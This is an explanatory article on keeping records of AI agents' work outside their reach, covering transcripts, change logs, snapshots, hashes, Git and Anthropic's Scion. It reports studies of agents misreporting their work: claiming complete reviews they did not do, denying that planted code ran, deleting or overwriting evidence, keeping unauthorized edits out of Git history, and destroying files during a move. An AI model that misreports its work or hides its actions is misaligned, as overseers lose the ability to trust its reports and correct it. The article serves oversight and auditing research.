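# Independently auditable environment state and the oversight of AI agents

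## What an independent record of an agent's work is

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands on a computer, editing files, querying a database, sending email or calling an outside service. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus the "scaffolding software" that supplies the tools. This software, which engineers also call the harness, carries messages between the model and its tools and usually writes the log of the run.

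Environment state is everything the agent's actions can change: files, running processes, databases, accounts and outside systems. It does not include the agent's context, which is the text the agent has read and written so far. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theory of agents that can revise work in progress, separates the two because they behave differently when something goes wrong. An operator can always cut the context back to an earlier point, since it is only data, but this does not undo the agent's file changes, payments or messages.

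Anyone who oversees an agent wants to know what changed in the environment and whether they can reverse it. The agent will usually offer an answer, but it may be wrong. An independent record is one that another process writes and stores where the agent cannot alter it. A mail server's delivery log can be one, as can a database's change log on a machine the agent cannot access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for agents, meaning that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's actions during and after the run. NIST asked about progress in reversing an agent's unwanted actions through "undoes, rollbacks, or negations".

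### Four kinds of evidence

An agent's report is its own account of what it did, usually a closing message of a few lines. People read it first and often read nothing else. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives an example from travel support. A customer wants a quiet room, away from the elevators and ice machines. The agent looks up the booking and replies that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty, and the customer finds out at check-in.

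The transcript is the step-by-step record of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. It is far more detailed than the report, and it is the natural place to look for why an agent did something. But *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited the source code of sixteen agent frameworks and found that in every one, only the harness wrote the transcript. It also found that SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left material out. SWE-agent accepts one tool call per turn. When the model sent three at once, the harness rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved a transcript with neither the reply nor the rejection in it. Gaps from this or a similar cause appeared in 19 of 28 runs in one batch, and every one of those transcripts read as complete. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's own tools can also modify the files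 that hold its transcript, whereas an operating system's core program writes an audit trail that ordinary programs cannot change.

The final state is the environment as the agent leaves it. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, calls this the outcome. In its example of a flight-booking agent, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of the agent's closing message. A check of the final state would have caught the missing hotel request. Such a check reveals less about how the environment reached that state, because different sequences of actions can produce the same result. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts a case in which a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new sub-directory. The command to create the directory failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked, and each move command destroyed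 a file. The agent then listed the old directory, found no files, as it would have after a successful move, and declared that stage of the work complete.

The history of changes is the sequence of effects on the environment, as recorded by the program that caused or detected them. For instance, in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a monitor outside the agent's environment to log every file creation, change, deletion and rename. This let them compare the log with the report, the transcript and the final workspace.

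### Four questions to ask of any record

Whether a record of an agent's work is independent depends first on who writes it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that nobody can check a claim about an agent until the claim names the records that would settle it and who writes each one. Its example is an invented firm whose agent emails documents. The agent's log has valid signatures and lists three external emails with attachments, but the log of the firm's mail gateway, which every external email must pass through, lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The signatures authenticate the three entries in the agent's log but can't show whether one is missing, so nobody would have noticed the discrepancy without the gateway's log.

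*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) treats independence as a matter of degree and dismisses an audit built on self-reported logs as "a narrative, not evidence". That slightly overstates the case, because an agent's own log can still be evidence against the agent. Elsewhere in Zhao's example, an entry the agent wrote helps establish that it sent an email without the required approval. But a self-written log cannot show that nothing else happened.

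Whether the agent can alter a record is a separate question from who writes it. A separate monitoring program may write an accurate log but save it in a folder where the agent has permission to delete files. Conversely, an agent may send its own entries to a service that refuses all edits, in which case the entries are permanent but may have been false or incomplete from the start. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades protection against alteration on a scale that runs from none, through logs that only accept additions, to hash chains and digital signatures. The upper grades are tamper-evident, which means that a reader can detect a later alteration even if nothing prevented it.

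Records also differ in which effects they cover and in how much detail. A mail gateway's log, for example, doesn't cover files. Nian and colleagues describe an audit log with an entry for a database call but without the query or the data it returned, so an auditor can tell that something happened but can't reconstruct what. Even careful outside records are incomplete. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger of every message between harness and model, every process the agent started and every file change. For the last command of a run, the ledger held only the exit code, a number that a program returns to signal success or failure, because the command's printed output never went back to the model.

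The last question is whether the record allows a rollback, that is, a return to an earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for exact restoration. The earlier state must have been recorded in full. Whoever restores it must already have the authority to write it back without another person's intervention. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state in the meantime. They note that an audit log may meet only the first requirement. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that rollback was the rarest capability in the systems it covered. Undoing effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion, was even rarer than restoring the agent's own stored facts.

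A good answer to one of these questions implies little about the others. A file monitor's log can list every deletion on a machine, to the second, without holding any of the deleted contents. A snapshot taken at midnight can restore those files, but it contains no trace of a document that an agent created at nine, uploaded at ten and deleted at eleven. Restoring a file can also erase legitimate work. In eight trials, Waghmare and Sufi left an agent's edit in place, added a later legitimate edit to the same file, and then restored the file from a copy made before both edits. Both edits were lost in every trial.

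### Six terms from data storage

Version control software keeps successive versions of a set of files. *Getting Started*, the opening chapter of the manual for Git, the most widely used such program, explains that a user can compare versions, see who last modified something, and return one file or a whole project to an earlier state. The software keeps only the versions that somebody chose to save, so it has no record of a file that an agent creates and deletes between two saves.

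A transaction log is a database's ordered record of changes. Many databases write each change to this log before changing the main data files, which lets them recover after a crash. With a full backup and the log from that moment on, an administrator can rebuild the database as it stood just before a mistaken command. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) proposes a log for agents modeled on this write-ahead log, with a similar entry for every tool call and file modification. A transaction log is meant to record changes, so an agent that only reads customer data, and perhaps copies it elsewhere, ordinarily leaves nothing in it.

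A snapshot is a saved copy of a system's state at one moment. It may cover a folder, a disk, or a whole virtual machine including its memory. Rolling back replaces the present state with that copy, so any work done since the snapshot is lost.

An append-only log accepts new entries at the end and no changes to old ones, so a writer corrects an error by adding another entry. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), an open-source research assistant, keeps this kind of log as a plain-text file in the project folder, with one line for each action the agent takes. If the storage does not enforce the append-only rule, any program that has write access and does not follow the rule can still change the file.

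When a program changes part of a file, copy-on-write storage writes the new version to free space and keeps the old one for as long as a snapshot needs it. The snapshot and the live disk share everything that has not changed, so a snapshot of even a very large disk takes little time and, at first, almost no space. That makes it practical to take one before each risky step. The old and new data usually sit on the same hardware, though, so a disk failure can destroy both.

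A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character changes the code, and with a sound method such as SHA-256, nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. If someone stored a file's hash last week in a place the agent could not reach, a matching hash today shows that the contents are the same. A mismatch shows that the contents differ, but the old contents can't be recovered from the hash.

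### Three invoices and an email

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an agent to add a client's name to the start of three file names, `march.pdf`, `april.pdf` and `may.pdf`, and then email the client that the three invoices are ready in a shared folder. The agent renames the March and April files. It then runs a clean-up script, which deletes the May file. Finally, it sends the email. The storage system took a snapshot of the folder at 9:00, a monitor on another machine logs file changes, and the mail server logs deliveries.

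| Evidence | Files | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Report | "Renamed all three invoices" | "Told the client they are ready" |
| Transcript | Two rename commands; one command that started the script and printed nothing | The address, the text and a reply that the server accepted the message |
| Final state | Two invoices with new names and no third | A copy in the sent folder |
| History of changes | Two renames at 10:02; deletion of `may.pdf` at 10:03 | Delivery to the client's mail server at 10:04 |

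Nothing in the report would lead the bookkeeper to look further. Someone reading the transcript carefully might count two renames where there should be three, but wouldn't see the deletion, because it happened inside the script. *K-Dense BYOK* deals with the same problem in analysis scripts. Commands are opaque, so the only way to tell what one did is to compare the folder before and after it runs.

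The final state shows that May is missing, but not whether the agent deleted it, moved it or never had it. Comparing the folder with the snapshot narrows this down. The two renamed files have the same hashes as the old March and April, so the agent changed only their names, and no file now in the folder has May's hash. The monitor's log shows that May was deleted and when. It doesn't record why the agent ran the script, so the bookkeeper has to check the transcript for that.

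The renames are easy to reverse because the log holds the old names and no content was lost. The log can't restore the May file, so the bookkeeper needs the snapshot. The bookkeeper should copy only that file from it, because rolling back the whole folder would also erase anything a colleague had saved there since 9:00. Any edits made to the May file between 9:00 and 10:03 are lost unless somebody kept another copy.

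Vanlightly points out that the email cannot be unread once the recipient has read it. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate delivery to an outsider as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. The bookkeeper can still take a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one, such as sending a second email with a correction. That may be unnecessary here, because the first email will be accurate if May is back in the folder before the client looks. If the agent had attached the invoices and sent them to the wrong client, restoring the snapshot would not have helped.

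## Agents' reports compared with records kept outside their reach

In the invoice example, the agent's report gave no sign that a file was missing. Several studies from 2026 compared agents' reports with other evidence of the same work to measure how often agents misreport it. The misreports they found fall into three kinds. An omission leaves out something the reader needed to know. An overstatement claims more than the agent did, or more than its evidence supports. A false denial says that something did not happen when it did. The distinction matters because a record that exposes one kind may not expose another.

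### Planted code and an outside monitor

The October 2026 experiment by Yang and colleagues concerns code that can run during routine work without anyone asking for it. It relies on how the programming language Python finds modules, which are files of ready-made code. When a program imports a module, Python may search the current folder before its own library, so a file there with the module's name takes the real module's place. The researchers planted one such file in each agent's workspace. It provided everything the real module offers, so the agent's programs still worked, but it also wrote a small marker file to disk. The marker was harmless, but an attacker could have put any code in the planted file.

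Fifteen models attempted the task six times each, for 90 trials, all using the same harness in virtual machines with no network connection. The agent received a one-sentence request to process some data and no warning about the planted file. In half the trials, the file replaced a module that programs usually import by name. In the other half, it replaced a module that other library code loads in the background, so an agent could run the planted code without mentioning the module.

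Each trial produced two logs. The test platform saved the agent's text, its commands, their output and the time of each command. The file monitor outside the agent's environment covered both the workspace and the marker's path. The researchers needed both logs because the command log could show that the agent started Python but not necessarily which files Python loaded, and the file log could show that something appeared at the marker's path but not what put it there. They matched the two logs by time. If the marker appeared while a command was running, they could trace the execution to that command, and a fresh write during a later command indicated another execution. They counted a trial as triggered only if both logs confirmed that the planted code had run.

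It ran in 62 of the 90 trials: 23 of the 45 with a directly imported module and 39 of the 45 with a background one. In 45 of the 62, it ran again at a later step. Only GPT-6 Astra avoided it in all six of its trials. That model always started Python from a different folder, and nothing in its recorded text shows that it had noticed a risk.

Only 13 of the 62 triggered trials ended with a report that mentioned the security issue. In 46, the agent wrote something at some point that showed awareness of a risk, and in 28 it explicitly recognized that the local file was standing in for a library module. At least 33 agents therefore wrote about a risk but did not report it. Not all of them necessarily knew that the code had already run. Some had only remarked, for example, that the file would write something to disk if a program imported it.

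Three of the 13 reports that mentioned the issue denied that the code had run, but the outside logs showed 2, 6 and 19 executions in those trials. In the trial with 19 executions, the agent, running on GLM-5.3, had claimed that the file never ran. A reader would probably find such a report more reassuring than one that omitted the issue, since the agent seems to have found a danger and avoided it.

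The workspace was also an unreliable record. In 10 triggered trials, the agent had deleted the marker (six trials) or overwritten it (four) by the end. GPT-5.6 Luna deleted it in one trial and saved its task summary over it in another. Anyone who later opened that file would have found an ordinary summary, though the agent may not have been trying to hide anything.

The experiment used three trials per model and condition, with one harness and one trick, and some agents suspected that they were being tested. It is good evidence that reports and workspaces can both fail to show an event, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens elsewhere. Three false denials are far too few to estimate a rate.

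### When a full history is worth its cost

Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler check, inferring execution from the state of the marker file alone. It agreed with the full audit in 89 of 90 trials. In the remaining trial, the agent rewrote the planted file, started Python from outside the workspace and saved its own report at the marker's path. The simpler check therefore recorded an execution, although the planted code had never run.

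Watching one file was therefore nearly as good as logging everything, but checking for that file only at the end would not have been enough. The single-file check presumably watched the marker's path while the agent was working. In six triggered trials the marker no longer existed when the agent finished, so a check made only then would have passed all six as safe. Counting the one false alarm as well, it would have agreed with the audit in only 83 trials.

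Watching one file worked because the researchers had written the planted code and knew where it would leave a trace. Someone overseeing an agent in a real project wouldn't know where to look, because hostile code might write to any file, or copy a password and write nothing. A broader history also shows details that a single marker can't, such as which command set off the code, how many times it ran, and what the agent had written about the risk by then.

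Checking the end state takes little effort and is probably enough if a mistake would leave a lasting trace in a known place that the agent has no reason to touch. Keeping a history is worth the extra effort if the agent can remove the trace, if nobody knows in advance where to look, or if the harm could be over before the task ends.

### Claims of a complete review

Agents are more likely to review documents than to encounter a planted module. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (September 2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues gave twelve models five review tasks and asked them to report how they had scoped the work. The tasks ranged from a security audit of 100 code files to a planning brief based on 519 documents. Eight of the models ran in their makers' own command-line products. The researchers counted a file as touched if a tool call returned at least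 one line unique to it, a generous standard.

In 774 of the 1,140 runs, or 67.9%, the agent left at least one file untouched. It admitted this in 19.6% of the incomplete reviews. In 52.8% it explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. In one extreme case, Claude Sonnet 5 saw text from one of 240 files of mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

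The omissions are harder to notice, because every statement in the report may be true. When asked whether a payments service was ready for release, GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". It had, but it never read 85 of them. Compiling a file translates it for the computer without showing its text to the model.

The final state of the files can't show whether an agent read them, because reading a file does not change its contents. A log of file access could also mislead, since a compiler has to open a file to translate it. To check whether the text reached the model, an overseer needs the messages between the model and its harness. Smyth and colleagues took these messages from transcripts, but the products they were testing wrote most of those transcripts, so the evidence is less independent than a log from an outside file monitor. If a harness failed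 to save a tool result, an agent could appear to have skipped a file that it had read.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted to a partial review missed even more, 76.8%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

Agents were no more candid about incomplete reviews when they worked more thoroughly. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required agents to delegate part of the reading to subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts) or prohibited delegation. Delegation raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, but the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report, by either omission or overstatement, also rose, from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from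 276 to 183 out of 600, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

The researchers used large, nested collections because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behavior, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, so 67.9% is not an estimate of the rate for everyday reviews. They also used a language model to sort incomplete reviews into admissions, omissions and overclaims. When they repeated the sorting eight times, the model gave the same answer every time for 91.1% of runs, which shows that it was consistent but not that it was correct.

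### Unfaithful reports in real coding sessions

A different team from the one that ran the module experiment studied reports on work that developers had actually assigned (Yang, He and colleagues, *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, November 2026). The team randomly drew 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions whose developers agreed to share them, and obtained 435 work reports. They compared the claims in each report with the messages and tool results that came before it, and called a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record could support. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

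The team also studied 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. Some were small slips, such as a count of 14 pending to-do files when there were ten. But 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the project's main repository instead of the contributor's copy, so the upload did not update the proposed change the user was waiting for.

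Another agent ran Biome, a linter, which checks source code for errors and untidy formatting. The agent filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked", which left "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." It then reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print the same summary line when it has found problems. The filter would have removed any warnings. Someone reading the transcript could have seen that the claim lacked support, but would have had to check the files again to learn that it was false.

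Misleading omissions are hard to count in real sessions because every report leaves out most of what happened. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, 2026) examined 5,115 sessions from the same collection and found that a report referred to about one action in eleven. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. A report that listed all 59 would be tedious, so a low share isn't a fault in itself. An omission misleads when the missing action would have changed what the reader did next, and counting the omitted actions doesn't show which ones would have.

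Yang, He and colleagues used their catalogue of errors to build an automatic checker, FaithDetector, on GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable claims in a report, compares each with the transcript up to that point, and returns a verdict with evidence. As a baseline, the team gave the same model the same material and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. On 2,356 claims, FaithDetector caught 86.98% of the unfaithful ones, and the baseline caught 59.71%. When FaithDetector flagged a claim as unfaithful, it was correct 90.93% of the time, compared with 78.75% for the baseline. Its macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and weights faithful and unfaithful claims equally, was 93.06%, compared with 80.42% for the baseline.

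That is good enough to tell a reviewer where to look, though the detector still missed about one unfaithful claim in eight. Some of its alarms were pedantic. For example, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a certain file because the agent had not checked for the file afterwards, even though the command normally creates it. The detector and the people who labeled the test data both worked from the transcript, so neither could identify events missing from it.

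### Where the 22.58% figure comes from

Smyth and colleagues also cite field data from 20,574 coding sessions, reported in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An agent misreported its own work in 22.58% of the misalignment episodes in those sessions. This percentage is a share of episodes, not sessions.

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 search the sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. In a second pass, the model discarded almost half of the candidates because the conversation did not support them, which left 16,118 episodes. It then labeled each episode with one or more problems. It labeled 22.58% of the episodes, or about 3,640, as "inaccurate self-reporting". In most of these, the agent had claimed success or completion too early. For example, a developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a feature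 was complete, and the agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a required column.

The 22.58% is therefore a share of the complaints that developers made in the chat. A session can contain several episodes or none, so nobody can convert the figure into a share of sessions or reports, and it does not conflict with the 37.24% of reports that Yang, He and colleagues found. The labels were fairly reliable. Two experts judged 93% of a sample of 200 episodes to be genuine, and the model's labels for the type of problem matched expert labels in 84% of another 100. The larger limitation is that the data leave out problems developers never noticed. Developers usually discovered a false claim by running the software or looking at the result, so they would miss an omission that caused no visible trouble.

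The share of episodes labeled as inaccurate self-reporting rose between February 2025 and April 2026, even as the overall rate of misalignment fell. This could mean that agents' reports improved more slowly than their code. But the rise is not statistically significant in either code-editor or command-line sessions alone. Part of it may come from a shift toward command-line sessions, where inaccurate self-reporting makes up 26.66% of episodes, compared with 20.36% in code-editor sessions.

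### Which records expose which misreports

An omission gives the reader no claim to check, so someone has to start from another record and look for what the report leaves out. The 49 silent trials in the module-shadowing experiment were found this way. For omitted changes, the best record is a history of changes kept outside the agent's environment, because it survives if the agent cleans up its environment. That history doesn't show what the agent read, so finding omissions about reading requires the messages between model and harness.

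The right record for checking an overstatement depends on whether the claim is about a result or the work behind it. The final state is the best test of a result, which is why state-based graders use it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' closing messages in simulated customer service with the outcome recorded in the system. The agent claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failed runs. These false claims occurred in 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could also check the result. One such setting isn't enough to show that the customer's check caused the lower rate.

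Reading the transcript was a poor substitute. Advani gave transcripts to five language models, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence of success. FaithDetector did much better from transcripts, but it used a newer model and only had to determine whether the transcript supported each claim, not whether the task had succeeded.

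Checking an agent's claims about what it did usually requires the transcript. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe a session in which an agent reported "All tests pass" when it had searched through test files but never run a test. The list of commands revealed that the report was unfounded. The state of the code could not have done so, because the tests might well have passed if the agent had run them.

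One log entry is enough to refute an agent's false denial if the log covers the event and the agent can't erase the entry. Confirming a true denial is much harder because the record has to be complete. A file monitor could support a claim that an agent never changed a particular file, but not a claim that it never sent the contents to anyone. An agent from the coding company Replit reportedly told a user, falsely, that a rollback was impossible. That statement was about what could be done, not what had happened, so the way to test it is to try the rollback.

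A reader may also not notice when a transcript is wrong. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 transcripts, such as turning a failed test into a passing one. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered transcripts and 5% of the originals. On a later set of runs, they instead compared each transcript mechanically with the ledger they kept outside the harness. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered transcripts.

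### False reports without intent

These comparisons cannot show that an agent meant to deceive. Smyth and colleagues' definition of overclaiming requires no judgment about intent, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich state that their data do not show intent.

Some misreports look more like faulty reconstruction. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, reports tended to match the agent's actions when it had kept to its plan. The further the agent departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. An agent that fills in its summary from its plan could easily make a false claim. Similarly, when Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single defective mathematical proof, it sometimes restated the faulty step correctly and then certified the proof. They suggest that the model recognized a familiar argument and did not check the proof it was given.

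Carelessness alone may not explain why so many errors make the work look better than it was. Smyth and colleagues think training may be partly responsible. If graders reward a convincing summary and can't tell whether the agent did the work, a model may learn to claim it finished a task, which is much easier than finishing it. They did not test this explanation. Even if it is right, a habit learned from such rewards is different from a plan to mislead a particular user.

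An agent can also pass on false information that it could not have detected. In one experiment, Dai and colleagues rigged a harness to change failing test results into passing ones before they reached the model or the transcript. Comparing the model's messages with the transcript did not reveal the change, because both contained the same false result. But the outside ledger also held each test program's exit code, which exposed the change in all 11 runs with a failing result.

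## Version control for code: Git and Anthropic's Scion

Before they could check agents' reports, Yang and colleagues had to set up a file monitor, and Dai and colleagues had to set up a ledger. Developers who give agents coding work usually have a record already, because they keep their projects under version control, most often with Git. The version history is detailed and easy to search, but its independence depends on who controls the copy, and it covers only part of an agent's work.

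### How Git stores a project

A Git repository is a project's files together with their saved history. Git stores each file's contents as an object named by a hash of those contents. With Git's traditional hash, a file containing only the word "hello" and a line break gets a name beginning `ce01362` on every computer. If the same file appears in fifty places, Git stores its contents once.

For each folder, Git writes a list, called a tree, of the name and hash of each file and subfolder. It then hashes the list. Because a folder's list includes the hashes of its subfolders, the top folder's hash depends on every file in the project.

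A commit is a saved version of the project, recorded as a short text containing the hash of the top folder, the hash of the previous commit (its parent), a message, and the author's name, email address and date. The hash of this text is the commit's identifier. The first commit has no parent, and a commit that merges two lines of work has two. A branch is a name, such as `main`, that points to the latest commit in a line of work.

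Suppose a project has three commits, A, B and C, and someone wants to remove one line from a file as it stood in A. Removing the line changes the file's hash, which changes the folder list that contains it and, in turn, the hash of the top folder. A contains that top hash, so the edited A gets a new identifier. B contains A's old identifier, so Git has to write a new B to attach it to the edited A. The new B also has a new identifier, so Git has to write a new C as well. If a thousand commits came after A, all thousand identifiers would change.

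Anyone who noted C's identifier last week can therefore tell that someone has rewritten the history, even if the edit was a single character near the beginning. A newcomer who sees only the rewritten version can't, because its hashes are consistent with each other. Git's history is tamper-evident only to someone who kept an old identifier or an old copy. (Some append-only logs arrange hashes in a similar way to prove that they contain an entry without revealing the rest.)

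Git's traditional hash, SHA-1, is weaker than the SHA-256 method described earlier. In 2017 researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. Git now checks for files built by that kind of attack, and a project can use SHA-256 instead of SHA-1.

### What a reviewer can do with the history

A diff lists the lines that differ between two versions. To make one, Git compares the two top folders, skips every subfolder whose hash is the same in both, and works down to the files that changed. Git doesn't use the author's description, so the diff of an agent's commit includes every change to the files Git tracks, even if the agent's closing message leaves one out. A reviewer can read ten changed lines in a million-line project and know that the commit didn't change the others.

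The blame command shows which commit last changed each line of a file. A developer who finds a strange line can then look up the whole change, with its date and message.

Bisect helps when something has broken and nobody knows which commit broke it. The developer names one version that works and one that doesn't. Git picks a version about halfway between them, the developer or a script tests it, and the result rules out roughly half of the remaining commits. Ten tests are enough to find the faulty commit among about 1,000, and fifteen among 30,000.

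Protected branches are a feature of hosting services such as GitHub, not of Git's data storage. An administrator chooses a branch, usually `main`, and sets conditions for changing it. The server can then reject uploads that would replace existing history and merges that lack a passing test run or another person's approval.

### One change from edit to merge

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair the clean-up script that deleted the May invoice. The script should move unrecognized files to a trash folder instead of deleting them.

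The agent first clones the repository, which copies the files and their history from the company's server into its sandbox. It starts a branch called `safe-cleanup` and edits `cleanup.py`. Git has not yet saved the edit.

The agent tests the script on a real folder of invoices by changing `local.cfg`, a settings file that Git is configured to ignore. The first attempt has a bug and deletes two invoices. The agent fixes the bug, restores the settings and commits the new `cleanup.py`. It then notices a spelling mistake in the commit message and amends the commit. Git creates a replacement commit with a new identifier and moves the branch to it. Both versions of the commit exist only in the sandbox.

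Next, the agent pushes the branch, which uploads the amended commit to the server. The agent then opens a pull request, a page where other people can read the diff, comment and approve. The server runs the project's automatic tests on a fresh copy of the code, a practice called continuous integration, or CI. Meanwhile, the host may prepare the merge. GitHub (2023) explains in *Scaling merge-ort across GitHub* that its servers have already assembled the merged version by the time a developer is ready to accept it. Here, a developer reads twelve changed lines in one file and approves them, the tests pass, and the server adds the change to `main`.

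If the new script is faulty, a developer can revert the change. Git then adds a commit that undoes it, and both commits stay in the history. This restores `cleanup.py`, but not any customer files the script has already damaged.

The developer approved an accurate and complete diff that contained no trace of the two deleted invoices.

### What Git leaves out

The first, faulty `cleanup.py` was never committed, so a reviewer can't recover the code that deleted the invoices. If an agent resets its working folder to the last commit, Git also discards the uncommitted edits, including those a person made in the same folder.

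Developers tell Git to ignore files that don't belong in a shared history, such as passwords, local settings, downloaded packages and build output. These files don't appear in ordinary diffs or in clones, but they can still determine what a program does, as `local.cfg` did.

Git also doesn't record commands whose effects fall outside the repository. If an agent emailed a customer and altered a database while editing code, its commit could be the same as if it had only edited the code. Smol AI's *High-Throughput Agents Need a Routed Monorepo* describes a system called Forge, in which source code was in branches, the purpose of the work in tickets, test results in CI and the live state in the deployment system. Agents worked out how these were connected in conversation. An auditor with only the branches would lack most of this information.

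The person or program making a Git commit can enter any author name and date. Willison (2026) used this harmlessly in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*. Anthropic publishes past versions of the standing instructions it gives its Claude chat models, and Willison had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turn them into a repository with "fake git commit dates". Readers can use Git's tools to see how the instructions changed, but the dates are not when the commits were made. A cryptographic signature is better evidence of authorship because it shows that the signer had a particular key. The server's log can also show which account pushed a commit, regardless of the name in it. Neither does much to distinguish an agent from a developer if the agent uses the developer's key and account.

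Local history is easy to rewrite, and developers often do so to combine small commits or correct commit messages. Git keeps a private list of the commits each branch recently pointed to, which helps undo mistakes, but it stores the list in the same folder as everything else the agent can change. Agents can also damage that folder unintentionally. In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer, an engineer on Databricks' source control team, describes building safeguards against agents that leave Git repositories extremely slow.

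Finally, a diff doesn't contain the reason for a change. The commit message may give one, but when an agent writes that message, it can omit or overstate things just as it can in its closing message. Zed's *Software Is Made Between Commits* argues that the conversation that produces the code is becoming the real source of software, and that Git's separate commits were a poor fit for it from the start. Zed has an interest in this argument because it is building a product to replace those commits. The argument is still right about audits, because someone would have to read the transcript to learn why the agent pointed the script at real invoices.

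Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a safety document from April 2026, reports a case in which a model kept unauthorized edits out of Git history. A clean history is thus weak evidence that an agent made no other edits. To rule them out, an overseer also needs an external file log.

### Where the independence comes from

An agent that controls a Git repository can rewrite the commits and compute new hashes, so the hashes don't make the history independent of the agent. Storing the history on a server doesn't by itself make it independent either. *git at any scale*, from Cursor, a coding company that hosts repositories, notes that Git treats every copy as equal, so a server's copy has no special status over a laptop's. Companies still rely on a central host.

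A server copy is an independent record only if the agent's account can add commits but can't replace or delete existing ones, switch off the branch's protection, or approve its own pull requests. An agent with an administrator's password can do all of these things, which makes the server copy no more independent than the one in the sandbox.

Even a well-protected server records only the commits it receives. In the example, it received the amended commit but never the original. A team can shorten the unrecorded period by having the harness push to a separate branch every few minutes. This saves more intermediate versions of tracked files but still misses ignored files and effects outside the repository.

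Other people's clones also offer some protection. If someone rewrote `main` on the server, every developer with an older copy would still have the old identifiers, and Git would report at the next download that the histories had diverged. But a full clone also gives an agent more to read, including the answer in some coding tests.

### Scion moves the work to the server

In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) described how it had moved its main repository, a shared one that holds most of the company's code, from Git to its own system, Scion. Agents had sharply increased the number of changes to the repository. Anthropic merged an average of about 2,500 changes a day in May 2026, and by September the figure was over 30,000. The September figure seems to reflect the busiest days, since *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) describes a company chart in which daily merges were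 at about 17,000 in early September and peaked at 30,401 on September 9.

Reading the code created more load than changing it. Anthropic's CI system checks out the code (fetches a working copy) about 25 million times a day. The history of the main branch is almost 100 gigabytes, and a compressed working copy is over 25. If every CI job fetched a full copy, the traffic would exceed 600 petabytes (600 million gigabytes) a day. Anthropic avoided this with partial copies and, at the peak, several hundred internal mirrors of the repository, but these became harder to run as merges increased. According to *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026), the company then asked what version control would look like if its designers assumed from the outset that agents are always online.

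Scion's server makes commits, merges branches and searches the history, all of which Git does on the user's own machine. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic ditched Git for its own version control system* (2026), the client program on the user's machine only tracks local edits, manages files and keeps a limited cache. A job can download the folders it needs, or fetch each file when a program reads it. Checkouts that used to take minutes now take seconds. Seven people built Scion and its companion tools, including a code review tool called Antique, and completed the move from Git in five months.

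Scion's unit of work is the changeset, an entry in a write-ahead log like the ones databases use. A Git commit points to a tree that describes the whole project, whereas a changeset lists only the files that changed relative to its first parent, with pointers to their contents. The work needed to create a changeset therefore depends on the size of the change, not the size of the repository. Looking up information such as who last edited a line would be slow with only a list of changes, so the server builds separate indexes for blame and for each file's history.

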